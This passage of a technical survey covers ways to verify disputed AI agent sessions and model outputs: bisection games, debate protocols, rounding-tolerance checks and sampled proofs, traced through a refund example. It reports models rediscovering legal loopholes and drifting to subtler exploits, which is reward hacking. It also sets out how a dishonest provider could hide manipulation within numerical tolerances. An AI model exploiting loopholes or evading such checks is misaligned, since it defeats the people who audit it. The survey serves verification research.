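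Models can find loopholes without instructions to look for them. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, rebuilt 32 real regulations as they stood before lawmakers closed known loopholes. They trained a model to propose plans that scored well under those rules, and it rediscovered 61% of the loopholes on average. When the researchers added a patch for each successful exploit, training shifted the model towards subtler exploits. The model only wrote plans for a simulation, so the experiment doesn't show how often working agents exploit loopholes. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) also found that models exploited ambiguous requests when their assigned goal conflicted with the user's.

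Translating a policy into predicates can create further gaps. Hua and colleagues wrote 21 airline rules and 9 retail rules for τ³-bench, which cover only what tool calls and their results can show. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) uses a language model to extract only the rules stated explicitly in an agent's instructions and tool descriptions, so the purpose behind a rule is easily lost. *MANTRA* (2026), which also derives checks from written policies, acknowledges that passing every check proves compliance only if the checks perfectly capture the policy's intent.

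To address missing evidence, Hua and colleagues recommend designing agents and their rules together. The provider knows which facts its rules depend on, so it should make the agent record them. The improvement on τ³-bench from 18% to 60% supports this advice. Joint design can also close loopholes. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, changing an order locks it against further changes, so the ambiguities Cao found there never affected a result. The shop could likewise block changes to delivery dates after delivery.

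But a rule covers the delivery date only if its writer thought to include it. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, describes a design in which no action can break a declared rule, but concedes that the system will enforce a badly written rule just as strictly. Under verifiable agent insurance, the provider can close a loophole only by registering a new promise. A shop owner who lost money under the old wording gets nothing, and the provider keeps the owner's bond.

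## Narrowing a dispute to a single step

An auditor who replays a session or runs a predicate has to process the whole trace. That is easy with 64 records, but some adjudicators can do very little computing. A smart contract, for example, can't repeat a model call with billions of operations. If two parties each run the whole computation and get different results, such an adjudicator can still determine who is wrong by checking a single step.

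Computer scientists call this refereed delegation. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum designed it in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) for a client with a weak computer who gives the same task to several servers and wants the correct answer even if all but one lie. The longer version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes Quin, a prototype that works with ordinary Windows programs. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes Truebit, which is built around a similar procedure with Ethereum as the adjudicator.

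### Halving the disputed stretch

The parties treat the computation as a sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ. A state contains everything that determines how the computation continues, such as the contents of a program's memory. Each party can commit to a state with a Merkle root. In the version that van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich describe in *VerSum* (2014), the adjudicator finds the disputed step by bisection, which means repeatedly halving the stretch that contains it:

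1. Both parties confirm the starting state *s*₀ and submit a hash of their final state. If the final hashes match, there is no dispute.
2. The adjudicator sets *a* = 0 and *b* = *n*. The parties agree on the state at *a* and disagree at *b*.
3. Both parties submit a hash of their state at the midpoint between *a* and *b*.
4. If the hashes match, *a* moves to the midpoint. Otherwise, *b* does.
5. The parties repeat the last two steps until *a* and *b* are neighbors.
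6. The adjudicator obtains the parts of the agreed state that the next step needs, checks them against the agreed hash and carries out the step. Any party whose next state doesn't match the result loses.

The search takes ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ rounds, which is 20 for a million steps and 30 for a billion.

In the refund case, suppose again that the provider ran a carelessly modified harness and that the trace contains no manager's waiver. The provider claims that the promised harness produces all 64 records from the stored responses. The shop owner hires a programmer, whose replay gives "not eligible" at record 41. The replay can't continue from there, so the rules of the dispute put it in a fixed state called "invalid" for all later records. The two sides agree on the starting state and disagree after record 64:

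| Round | State compared | Result | Stretch still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After record 32 | Agree | 32 to 64 |
| 2 | After record 48 | Disagree | 32 to 48 |
| 3 | After record 40 | Agree | 40 to 48 |
| 4 | After record 44 | Disagree | 40 to 44 |
| 5 | After record 42 | Disagree | 40 to 42 |
| 6 | After record 41 | Disagree | 40 to 41 |

The adjudicator takes the agreed state after record 40, which includes "return window closed", and applies the return rule once. The result is "not eligible", so the provider loses.

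With so few records, the parties could skip the search if the provider had published a Merkle root covering all 65 states. The programmer could point to record 41, and the adjudicator could check that step. Bisection is more useful when there are too many states to hash in advance, because the parties hash only the states the adjudicator asks for.

### Why one honest party is enough

Suppose the challenger is honest and each step has only one correct result. Then all of the challenger's states are correct, and so is any state the parties agree on. The search ends with an agreed state followed by a disputed one, so the provider's version of the disputed state must be wrong. The provider can submit invented hashes during the search, but that only changes which of its false steps the adjudicator checks. The same argument protects an honest provider against a false challenge. A majority vote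 would protect neither side if most of the voters were dishonest.

The argument holds only if both parties answer, so each round needs a deadline, and whoever misses it loses. An honest party therefore has to stay online and get its answers to the adjudicator in time. Losing by missing a deadline doesn't show that the party's computation was wrong.

An honest party also has to redo the computation first, and Teutsch and Reitwießner think it is unrealistic to expect anyone to do this unpaid in a large public system.

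### Fewer rounds with more hashes

If each side has a day to answer, the refund dispute can take six days and a dispute over a billion steps a month. The parties can shorten this by dividing the disputed stretch into *N* parts instead of two. Each party then sends *N* − 1 hashes per round, and the search takes ⌈log_N *n*⌉ rounds. For the 64 records:

| Parts per round | Rounds | Hashes from each party |
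|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 8 | 2 | 14 |
| 64 | 1 | 63 |

A hash is usually only 32 bytes, so sending more hashes per round is often better than waiting for more rounds. If each round splits the disputed steps into 1,024 parts instead of two, a dispute over a billion steps takes three rounds instead of 30, and each party sends about 98 kilobytes in total. Computing and storing the states takes much more work than sending their hashes, especially when each state contains a large model.

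### Applying the search to neural networks

*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) applies bisection to the output of neural networks, with a smart contract as the adjudicator. It compiles the same program into two versions. The fast version runs on ordinary processors and GPUs and produces the result. The slow version, which the parties need only in a dispute, consists of simple machine instructions that the contract can also carry out. Bisection narrows the dispute to one of these instructions.

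Both versions must give exactly the same result, so Conway and colleagues use fixed-point numbers, which slightly reduce accuracy, and floating-point routines written in software to behave identically on every machine. The slow version can address only 4 GB of memory, but the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model takes up about 26 GB, so they split the search into several phases and load data only when a step needs it. The model ran on a PC with 32 GB of memory and no GPU. A cryptographic proof for a model with just one million parameters took about 80 minutes at the time.

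Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, stop the search earlier, at a single operator, such as one matrix multiplication. They designed the procedure mainly for disputes over training, but it also works for producing responses. One phase finds the training or inference step where the parties first differ, and another finds the first differing operator within that step. For each operator, the parties submit a hash of a record that lists its type, its connections, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The adjudicator's task depends on where the two records for the disputed operator differ:

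| Difference | How the adjudicator decides |
|---|---|
| Operator or connections | Compares both records with the agreed model |
| Input | Checks which hash belongs to the agreed starting data or to an earlier operator's output |
| Output | Runs the operator |

The adjudicator has to do the model's arithmetic only when the outputs differ, and even then it needs about a hundredth of the resources required to run the whole model.

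Hashing the state of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in training took about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 chip, too long to do after every training step. The parties therefore save *N* checkpoints during the run and recompute only the disputed stretch in more detail. They repeat a share of

1/*N* + 1/*N*² + 1/*N*³ + … = 1/(*N* − 1)

of the training. With 20 checkpoints, that is 5.3% and takes a few hundred gigabytes of storage for this model's weights. With 100, it is 1%, but the storage grows to a few terabytes. In either case, at least two parties have to do the whole computation, which is still far cheaper than a cryptographic proof, at 10,000 times the cost of the computation or more.

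For a single response, which takes seconds, checkpoints hardly matter. Verde's reproducible arithmetic adds more overhead. It made the 8-billion-parameter model take about twice as long to respond, and the provider would have to use it for every response, including the vast majority that nobody disputes. Yao and colleagues avoid this slowdown by allowing for rounding differences when they search the operators. Arun and colleagues measured the hashing and the arithmetic but didn't time a complete dispute. They also left an Ethereum adjudicator for later, because Ethereum's smart contracts have no built-in floating-point arithmetic.

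Verde accepts the correct result if at least one party is honest. If all are dishonest, it accepts one of their wrong answers. Every party needs the model's weights, so a shop owner couldn't use the procedure to challenge a response from a closed model.

### When two honest runs differ

The argument that one honest party is enough fails if both sides rerun the whole agent, including the model. Suppose that in record 7, the model writes "I'll look up that order" in the provider's run and "Let me check that order" in the challenger's. Both runs are honest, but every later state includes the sentence written in that run, so the two sides' states never match again. The search compares the states after records 32, 16, 8, 4, 6 and 7, and ends at record 7, where the only difference is harmless wording.

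The adjudicator can't reach a fair verdict on that step. If it calls the model itself, it may get a third sentence that matches neither party's. If it rules against whoever differs from its own run, an honest party can lose a bond because the model chose a synonym. The search also never reaches the error in record 41. A provider that knows its harness made a mistake could welcome such a dispute, because any earlier difference in wording would stop the search before it reached the mistake.

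Making the model reproducible would solve this only for a provider that controls the model and the hardware, so most agents need a different solution.

### Arguing over one trace

The parties can instead argue over the trace to which the provider has already committed. Both replay it with the promised harness and take the wording in record 7 as an input, so neither has to reproduce it. If the harness also recorded its hidden inputs, such as the time, each step again has only one correct result, and one honest party is enough to reach the correct outcome.

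The price is that the search can no longer question the responses themselves. If the provider invented record 42, both sides would feed the same invention to the harness and agree on every state. A challenger who thinks that a stored response is false can name the record without any search, but the adjudicator then needs evidence from outside the harness:

| Disputed step | In the refund case | What can decide it |
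|---|---|---|
| Harness step | Record 41, which marks the case "eligible" | Running that part of the promised harness once |
| Tool call | Record 40, the order lookup | A receipt signed by the service, a notarized exchange, or a new call if the old data is public or restorable |
| Model call | Record 42, the request for a refund | The AI company's own copy of the response, a notarized exchange, or a numerical check if the weights are available |

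Harness steps are the easiest to decide. A person or an ordinary server can run them, but a smart contract would need another search within the step, because one record may involve thousands of machine instructions. Model calls can be the hardest. If the model is closed and there are no outside records, the AI company may be the only one who can tell whether a response is genuine.

### What AGNT2 leaves undecided

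Ruan and Zhang apply the same division in AGNT2, their blockchain design from April 2026. They treat a model's output as stored data and forbid the blockchain's own steps from reading the clock or using random numbers. A dispute would narrow to one such step, which a smart contract could check with an estimated 1.1 kilobytes of evidence. Ruan and Zhang haven't built this part yet.

The one-hour challenge period is long enough to start a dispute but probably not to finish one. A batch can contain 250,000 operations, so the search may take 18 rounds. If the two sides took turns and each needed the full five minutes allowed per round for getting a transaction onto the blockchain, the search would last three hours.

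If a service always gives the same output for the same input, anyone can check its output by rerunning it on the stored input. Ruan and Zhang list this check as unavailable for language models at a temperature above zero. Setting the temperature to zero wouldn't reliably make it available, since batching and hardware can still change the output. With a language model, a challenger could prove that AGNT2 released a payment in the wrong order, but not that the paid-for answer was wrong.

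AGNT2 checks the form of an answer. If a model returns data in the wrong format and two retries also fail, the customer gets a refund. But if the answer has the right format and false content, the software still signs it. For now, Ruan and Zhang rely on damage to the service's reputation to discourage false answers. They suggest that a later arbitration system could consider reruns at a lower temperature and the opinions of other agents, but they leave its design open.

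### Debating random steps

A committed trace avoids the problem of randomness by taking every random result as given. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) shows that two parties can also dispute the random steps themselves. In the paper, AI model A claims a result for a long task, model B disputes it, and a verifier decides using a few human judgments. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest model does little more work than the task itself requires, and the verifier does much less.

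For tasks without randomness, one of their protocols is essentially a halving search. A describes the state in the middle of the computation, and B picks the half it considers wrong. They repeat this until one step remains for the verifier to check. A simpler protocol lets the participants question independent copies of each model. A writes out the whole computation and B points to a mistake, much as the programmer could point to record 41.

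With random steps, A and B would drift apart if each ran the task alone. They build one shared sequence of results instead. For each step with the possible results "yes" and "no":

1. A states the probability *p* of a "yes".
2. A and B each choose a random number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's choice. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point.
3. If the result is at most *p*, the step counts as "yes", otherwise as "no".
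4. B can stop the debate and dispute *p*. The verifier then samples that step many times. B wins if the share of "yes" results differs from *p* by more than a set margin, and otherwise A wins.

If B never objects, the last step gives the verdict. Neither model can steer the results, because the combined number is evenly distributed as long as one of them chose at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. A excludes a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects, human raters read that study, and A wins if about three-quarters of them find the flaw.

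Errors too small for the verifier to notice can add up over a long task, so the theorem has a stability condition. If the probabilities of the individual judgments change by at most δ, the probability that the whole task ends in "yes" must change by less than *K* × δ, for some constant *K*. Suppose a task succeeds only if all 100 of its judgments are "yes", and each is certain to be. Lowering each probability to 99% lowers the chance of success to 37%, so *K* must be more than 63. If a majority of "yes" judgments were enough, the same change would make almost no difference.

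The theorem covers tasks that end in "yes" either more than two-thirds or less than one-third of the time. If A's claim of "yes" is true and A follows the protocol, the verifier accepts it with probability at least 60%, however much computing power B has. If the claim is false and B follows the protocol, the verifier accepts it with probability at most 40%. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes mistakes rarer.

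The number of samples the verifier needs grows with *K*² but not with the length of the task. With the constants in the published protocol, though, one objection requires about 20 million samples even if *K* is 1, far more judgments than human raters could provide. Such constants are often larger than necessary, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues' computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones.

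In the refund case, this kind of debate could settle how likely the model was to request a refund, if the verifier could still sample the model. It couldn't settle whether the response in record 42 was genuine or whether the shop's rules allowed the refund.

### Replies to debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their honest models must predict human judgments very accurately. Their theorems also cover only arguments that a person could check in full, given enough time. Without this restriction, a dishonest model might quickly produce an argument with a flaw that an honest opponent would need an impossibly long time to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 paper by the same three researchers, returns to this problem.

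*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) uses two competing parties to find out which of two models is more accurate. Each party reports what it claims are the correct answers to many test questions, and the verifier looks up the answer to just one question on which they disagree. This saves a lot of work when each answer requires a laboratory experiment. In the most precise version, however, the parties' work can grow exponentially. A company could use this comparison to choose a model for its agent, but a model that is more accurate on average may still have been wrong about a particular refund.

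Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that one can count on having two equally capable models, one of them truthful. They remove the opponent and have a single model prove its result to the verifier. This works for robust tasks, in which the result stays the same even if a small share ε of the answers from outside sources changes. The verifier has to check only about 1/ε answers, up to a constant factor. If 1% of the answers could change without affecting the result, the verifier would need on the order of a hundred checks, however long the task.

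Some condition of this kind is unavoidable for a single model. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every task. If the result depends on every answer, the verifier must check all of them. The refund session isn't robust either, because a single order lookup determines whether the refund was proper. Random checks of a few records would probably miss a false lookup, but a shop owner who knows when the order arrived could point to it immediately.

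## Checking a disputed model call within a rounding tolerance

The search for a disputed step can end at a model call, such as record 42, where the refund agent's model asked for the refund. If the model is open, anyone can run it again on the recorded input. But the numbers will differ slightly on a different GPU, even if the provider was honest. TAO, the system of Yao and colleagues, therefore accepts any result within a tolerance.

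### From a whole model to one operator

The models that Yao and colleagues tested consist of between 1,000 and 5,000 operators each, such as single matrix multiplications. TAO has four phases:

1. The model's owner publishes commitments to the weights, to the graph (the list of operators and their connections) and to a set of tolerances for each operator.
2. The provider runs the model and publishes a hash that covers the weights, the graph, the input, the output, and details of the hardware and software. If nobody objects within the challenge period, the result becomes final and the provider gets paid.
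3. A challenger who has rerun the model and found a difference beyond the tolerance can open a dispute. The provider divides the graph into *N* consecutive slices and publishes hashes of each slice's inputs and outputs. The challenger reruns the slices and names the first one whose output is outside the tolerance. They repeat this within that slice until one operator remains.
4. An adjudicator checks that operator.

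The challenger compares the numbers themselves. Ordinary bisection compares hashes, which would fail here because two honest runs differ in their last digits almost everywhere. When the challenger names a slice, it accepts everything before that slice, so both sides agree on the inputs to the operator finally in dispute. With two slices per round, a dispute over the language model Qwen3-8B took 13 rounds. For BERT-large, an older text model, the number of rounds fell from about 11 with two slices to about three with twelve or more.

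The challenger can check the last operator in one of two ways. It can require the provider to prove that its output lies within a mathematical limit on rounding error, or it can call a committee vote, in which each member runs the operator and compares the result with tolerances measured in advance. The mathematical limit is usually enough to expose a provider that swapped in another model or secretly lowered the precision, because those changes produce large errors, but detecting subtler changes requires the committee.

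### How far rounding can move a sum

Under IEEE 754, the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic, the computer rounds the exact result of each basic operation to the nearest number it can represent. The computed result is therefore the exact one times (1 + δ), where δ is at most *u* in size. For 32-bit numbers (FP32), *u* is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006.

Adding three numbers involves two roundings:

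*ŝ* = ((*x*₁ + *x*₂)(1 + δ₁) + *x*₃)(1 + δ₂)

= (*x*₁ + *x*₂)(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) + *x*₃(1 + δ₂).

A sum of *n* numbers takes *n* − 1 additions, so each *x*ᵢ ends up with at most *n* − 1 factors of this kind. The product of *k* factors differs from 1 by at most

(1 + *u*)ᵏ − 1 ≤ γₖ = *ku* / (1 − *ku*), if *ku* < 1.

The inequality holds because (1 + *u*)ᵏ ≤ e^(*ku*) ≤ 1/(1 − *ku*). Adding up the largest possible errors of all the terms gives the bound on the computed sum *ŝ*, where *s* is the exact sum:

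|*ŝ* − *s*| ≤ γₙ₋₁ Σ|*x*ᵢ|.

Adding *n* terms rounds each term at most *n* − 1 times in any order, so the bound still holds when honest GPUs split up the same sum differently.

This is a worst case, in which every rounding error has the maximum size and none cancel. Higham and Mary, in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, instead treat the errors as independent random numbers with an average of zero. The constant then grows with the square root of the number of additions:

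γ̃ₖ = exp(λ√*k* *u* + *ku*² / (1 − *u*)) − 1 ≈ λ√*k* *u*.

The probability that the bound holds is at least 1 − 2exp(−λ²(1 − *u*)²/2). Yao and colleagues set λ to 4, which gives 99.93%.

Suppose an operator adds 4,097 positive and negative numbers. Their absolute values add up to 100, but most of them cancel, and the sum is 2. With 4,096 additions, the two bounds are:

- worst case: 4,096 × 2⁻²⁴ × 100 ≈ 0.0244
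- probabilistic: 4 × √4,096 × 2⁻²⁴ × 100 ≈ 0.0015

The probabilistic bound is 16 times tighter, but it treats rounding errors as random, and they aren't. *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021) describes such a bound as only a rule of thumb for ordinary rounding. The 99.93% figure also covers only one sum, but an operator can output thousands of numbers, and TAO rejects the output if even one exceeds its bound. Real errors are usually so much smaller than the bound that an honest provider is unlikely to fail the check, but Yao and colleagues don't report its false-alarm rate.

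For operators with several steps, TAO combines the new rounding error from each step with the error carried over from earlier steps. It doesn't carry errors from one operator to the next, because the worst-case bound for a whole model would be too large to be useful.

### Tolerances measured on real GPUs

The committee uses tighter tolerances, which come from measured differences between GPUs. Yao and colleagues calculated them as follows:

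1. They ran each model on 50 inputs, using four types of NVIDIA GPU: the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100.
2. For each operator, they compared the outputs of every pair of GPUs number by number, in absolute and relative terms.
3. They sorted the differences and noted a series of percentiles. The 50th percentile is the median difference, and the 100th is the largest.
4. At each percentile, they kept the highest value from any input and any pair of GPUs.
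5. They multiplied these values by three as a safety margin.

A provider's output has to stay within the threshold at every percentile. Suppose an operator's thresholds are 0.000003 at the median and 0.00003 at the maximum. If the provider shifts every number by 0.00002, the largest difference is within its threshold, but the median difference is far above its own. Percentile thresholds also work for outputs of different sizes, whereas separate limits for each number would not.

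Fifty inputs seem to have been enough for stable estimates, because the running medians for nine in ten operators drifted by no more than 5% over the last ten inputs.

In the example of the sum, suppose the measured threshold is 0.00003 and a reference run gives exactly 2. The three checks would judge the provider's result like this:

| Provider's result | Worst-case bound | Probabilistic bound | Measured threshold |
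|---|---|---|---|
| 2.03 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| 2.01 | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| 2.001 | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| 2.00002 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

For BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, the measured thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical bounds. For ResNet-152, an image classifier, typical errors of both kinds were around 0.00001.

### Attacks that stay within the tolerance

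A dishonest provider could alter a model's final choice by making many tiny changes to its intermediate results, each within the tolerance. A model gives each option, such as each possible next token, a score called a logit, and at temperature zero the software picks the option with the highest score. Yao and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows the model, the input and all the tolerances. The attack repeatedly calculates which small changes would most help the attacker's chosen option, applies them and trims any that exceed the tolerance.

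They sorted the targets into five groups by how far they were behind the model's original choice. The table gives the range of success rates across the groups:

| Model | Worst-case bound | Probabilistic bound | Measured thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4–12.6% | 0.6–2.4% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The measured thresholds stopped every attack, even when loosened by a factor of three. They also caused no false alarms in honest runs on 1,000 inputs.

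Each model faced 1,250 attacks under the measured thresholds, five on each of 250 inputs, and none succeeded. If all the attacks were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.24%, at 95% confidence. Attacks on the same input are probably related, and counting each input only once raises that limit to 1.2%. The limit for false alarms is 0.3%. At that rate, checking every call from a provider that handles 10,000 model calls a day would lead to about 30 unfounded disputes daily.

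A bigger problem is that the attacks had very difficult targets. For Qwen3-8B, even the closest group started an average of about 18 logits behind the model's first choice, a gap that makes a token about 66 million times less likely. A real attacker would wait until a useful alternative was close. Failed attacks still narrowed the gap by about 2 logits with the loosest thresholds and about 0.8 with the tightest.

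Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found in *MarginGate* that the top two tokens were less than 2 logits apart at 8% to 12% of steps in four Llama and Qwen models, and at 20% in a reasoning model. If the attack narrows small gaps as much as large ones, a provider could change roughly one token in ten while staying within the loosest thresholds. Yao and colleagues didn't test this, so their result mainly shows that an attacker can't force very unlikely tokens.

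They argue that a targeted attack would cost the provider more than its fee. But changing the right token could trigger a $480 refund, which may be far more than the fee for one response. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, point out that the provider also has to work out its changes while the customer waits, though they don't consider this a guarantee against an attack. Other checks with tolerances also miss changes that fall within them. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) explicitly treats changes within its measured error range as undetectable.

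### Near-tied tokens

Near-tied tokens can flip even when nobody cheats. Let *z*(*a*) be the logit of the top token *a* in one run, and Δ*z*(*a*) the change in that logit in another run. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state the exact condition. Token *a* loses its place if and only if some other token *b* gains more on it than the gap between them:

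Δ*z*(*b*) − Δ*z*(*a*) > *z*(*a*) − *z*(*b*).

Suppose the next token in record 42 can begin either a refund request or a refusal. On the provider's GPU, the refund's logit is 21.40001 and the refusal's is 21.40000, so the agent requests the refund. On the challenger's GPU, the refusal's logit is 0.00002 higher, so the agent refuses. Both parties ran the model honestly and their logits agree within the tolerance, but only the provider's run leads to the $480 refund.

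More precise arithmetic makes such flips rarer. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three small models on maths and science problems with three types of GPU. They compared FP32 arithmetic with bfloat16, a common 16-bit format:

| | bfloat16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical change in the gap between the top two tokens | 0.063 | 0.00002–0.00004 |
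| Problems with different texts on at least two GPUs | 31–100% | 0–0.51% |

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found a similar contrast for another model, with differences in over 90% of texts in bfloat16 and 2.2% in FP32. As expected, tokens flipped where the gap between the top two candidates was small. The median gap at flipped tokens was 0.125 in both Cooper and colleagues' bfloat16 runs and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026).

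Higher precision makes flips rarer, but only exact agreement eliminates them. In Cooper and colleagues' data, about 1% of tokens were within 0.1 logits of a tie, and for smaller gaps the share fell only in proportion to the gap. Cutting rounding error tenfold therefore cuts flips only tenfold. On these figures, switching to another GPU in FP32 would flip about two tokens in a million. An agent that generates 100,000 tokens in a session would have roughly a one-in-six chance of at least one flip.

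### Responses with many tokens

Yao and colleagues tested only single forward passes, but a language model runs one for every token it generates. For longer responses, they suggest searching for the first disputed token and then for the disputed operator behind it. In a 500-token response, finding the token by repeatedly halving the search range would add nine rounds. But when two tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding could harmlessly change which one is chosen, and the search would end early at that token. A search over a whole session can end early in the same way when the wording differs.

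A proposed tie-break rule would keep honest runs from choosing different tokens when the top candidates are nearly tied, for example by always taking the one that comes first alphabetically. However, the rule needs a limit for what counts as "nearly tied", and honest runs can differ on whether a gap falls within it. If the limit is 0.001, the gap between the same two tokens could be 0.00099 on one GPU and 0.00101 on another.

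Du and colleagues tried a related rule on a small model, TinyLlama. They rounded logits to multiples of 0.001 and broke ties in favour of the token with the lowest number. On a set of maths problems, outputs in bfloat16 and another 16-bit format matched 41% of the time both with and without the rule. Switching between the formats typically changed a logit by about 0.026, so steps of 0.001 were too fine to help. Much coarser steps would create ties between tokens that the model clearly ranked differently.

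An auditor can avoid diverging texts by checking each forward pass separately, using the recorded tokens as input. When two tokens are nearly tied, this check has to accept either one, so the provider can pick the one it prefers.

### What the checks cost

The adjudicator checks only one operator, but the challenger must rerun the whole model to find out whether there is anything to dispute. Finding the operator then takes the challenger the equivalent of another 0.46 to 1.00 forward passes for Qwen3-8B, and up to 1.24 for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The challenger also needs hardware comparable to the provider's. On Ethereum's test network, a dispute used about 2 million units of gas, on which Ethereum bases its fees, compared with about 226,000 for publishing an unchallenged result.

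TAO adds only 0.3% to Qwen3-8B's response time, but this figure compares TAO's deterministic software settings with ordinary ones and leaves out the overhead of FP32. Most providers use 16-bit formats, which are faster and need less memory. Du and colleagues found that calculating everything in FP32 added 38% to the response time and roughly doubled the memory needed. In Chu and colleagues' tests with eight requests at a time, a method that stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32 took 2.3 to 4.7 times as long as bfloat16. This overhead would apply to every response, not only the disputed ones.

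Checking 16-bit calculations directly would take less computation but be much less reliable. In bfloat16, *u* is so large that *ku* reaches 1 after only 256 terms, as Higham notes in *Numerical Stability of Algorithms*, and the worst-case bound then places no useful limit on the error. Real errors are smaller, partly because programs add numbers in blocks, but they can still hide manipulation. Jin and colleagues found that harmful changes to a model's intermediate results were often no larger than honest bfloat16 errors. FP32 reduced the honest errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and they recommend it as the minimum precision for checking responses.

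Calculations labeled FP32 can run at lower precision. According to Cooper and colleagues, NVIDIA GPUs usually send FP32 matrix multiplications to tensor cores, fast circuits that first round the inputs to a shorter format. Tensor cores also don't follow the IEEE 754 rounding rules that TAO's theoretical bounds depend on, and their behavior differs between GPU generations. Yao and colleagues disabled the shorter format for their tests.

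### Access, committees and new hardware

Like Verde, TAO requires access to the model's weights, though a company with a closed model could give authorized auditors that access. Jin and colleagues instead propose having a trusted execution environment on the provider's side rerun selected parts of the model and reveal only whether the results match. The customer never sees the weights but has to trust the hardware.

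TAO also relies on an honest majority in the committee. Checking against the theoretical bound doesn't require trusting the committee, but it can't detect the subtlest manipulations, which a dishonest provider would most want a corrupt committee to approve.

A new type of GPU or a software update can push an honest provider's results outside the measured thresholds, putting its bond at risk. Yao and colleagues recommend approving hardware and software configurations in advance and updating the thresholds when a new configuration causes harmless differences.

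## Other ways to test which model produced a response

TAO's tolerance check requires a challenger to rerun the model on the input to record 42, where the refund agent asked for the refund. Other tests recompute much less, or tolerate differences in another way, and a few work without the model's weights. They also detect different kinds of cheating. A shop owner who doubts record 42 might suspect that the provider

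- ran a cheaper or compressed model instead of the agreed one,
- changed the agreed model's response from a refusal to a refund request, or
- ran the agreed model several times and kept the response it preferred.

A notarized connection to an AI company shows only that the provider did not edit the response after receiving it. The tests below check the computation itself or the service that performs it. Unless stated otherwise, the provider runs an open model on its own machines.

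### Opening a few random values

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check a response without rerunning the model. They treat the model as layers of neurons. Each neuron *j* computes a number, its activation, from the activations in the previous layer:

*a*ⱼ = φ(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ).

Here *w*ᵢⱼ are the model's weights and φ is a fixed function. A published commitment fixes the weights before anyone uses the model. The test then works as follows:

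1. The provider runs the model and sends the output, along with a Merkle root that covers every activation.
2. The checker picks a random neuron in the output layer.
3. The provider reveals that neuron's activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights between them, with the hashes that tie these values to the two commitments.
4. The checker recomputes the neuron from the revealed values and compares the results.
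5. The checker moves to a random neuron among those that feed into the first one, and repeats the last two steps until the path reaches the input.

In practice, the checker sends one random number that determines the whole path. The provider has to commit before it learns that number, so it can't correct only the neurons on the path.

Checking isolated neurons would be simpler but less reliable. Related models often have almost the same activations in their early layers, so a check there would usually pass even if the provider had run the wrong model. A path always passes through the late layers, where the models differ more, and ends at an input that the checker already knows.

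The test assumes that two models with clearly different outputs also have clearly different activations, a property called trace separation. Anchuri and colleagues prove that the chance of missing a substituted model is at most the chance that trace separation fails plus the chance that the random test misses a difference that exists. Their evidence that both chances are small comes from experiments. They compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, whose weights differ by only about 5%. The average gap between the claimed and the recomputed activations rose from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last, and every path they tried exposed the difference. When they tried to forge activations that would fit the agreed model, the gap never fell below 0.37 over about 3.5 million paths.

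The theorem covers only models whose outputs differ substantially, so a lightly compressed copy of the agreed model could escape detection.

For a 64-token input to Llama-2-7B, the test took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations and 12.4 milliseconds to check a path. A full cryptographic proof with zkLLM, which covers every step, took 388 seconds on the same machine. The sampled proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. It also reveals some of the weights, which a company with a closed model might not accept.

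To answer a challenge days after the refund, the provider would have to either store all the activations, about 200 megabytes for those 64 tokens, or reproduce them exactly. Sampled openings are therefore better suited to checks made right after each response.

### Many checks and a single call

If one check exposes cheating with probability *p*, then *k* independent checks expose it with probability

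1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

When the provider ran a clearly different model and committed to its activations, *p* was close to 1 in the experiments, so one path was enough. But *p* can be tiny if the provider runs the agreed model and makes one targeted change. For example, the provider might only have to raise the score of one token to turn a refusal into a refund request. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a random path has a 1 in 32,000 chance of starting at the altered token. The checker could always start at the token the provider chose, but the provider could then alter one of the 4,096 activations that feed into it.

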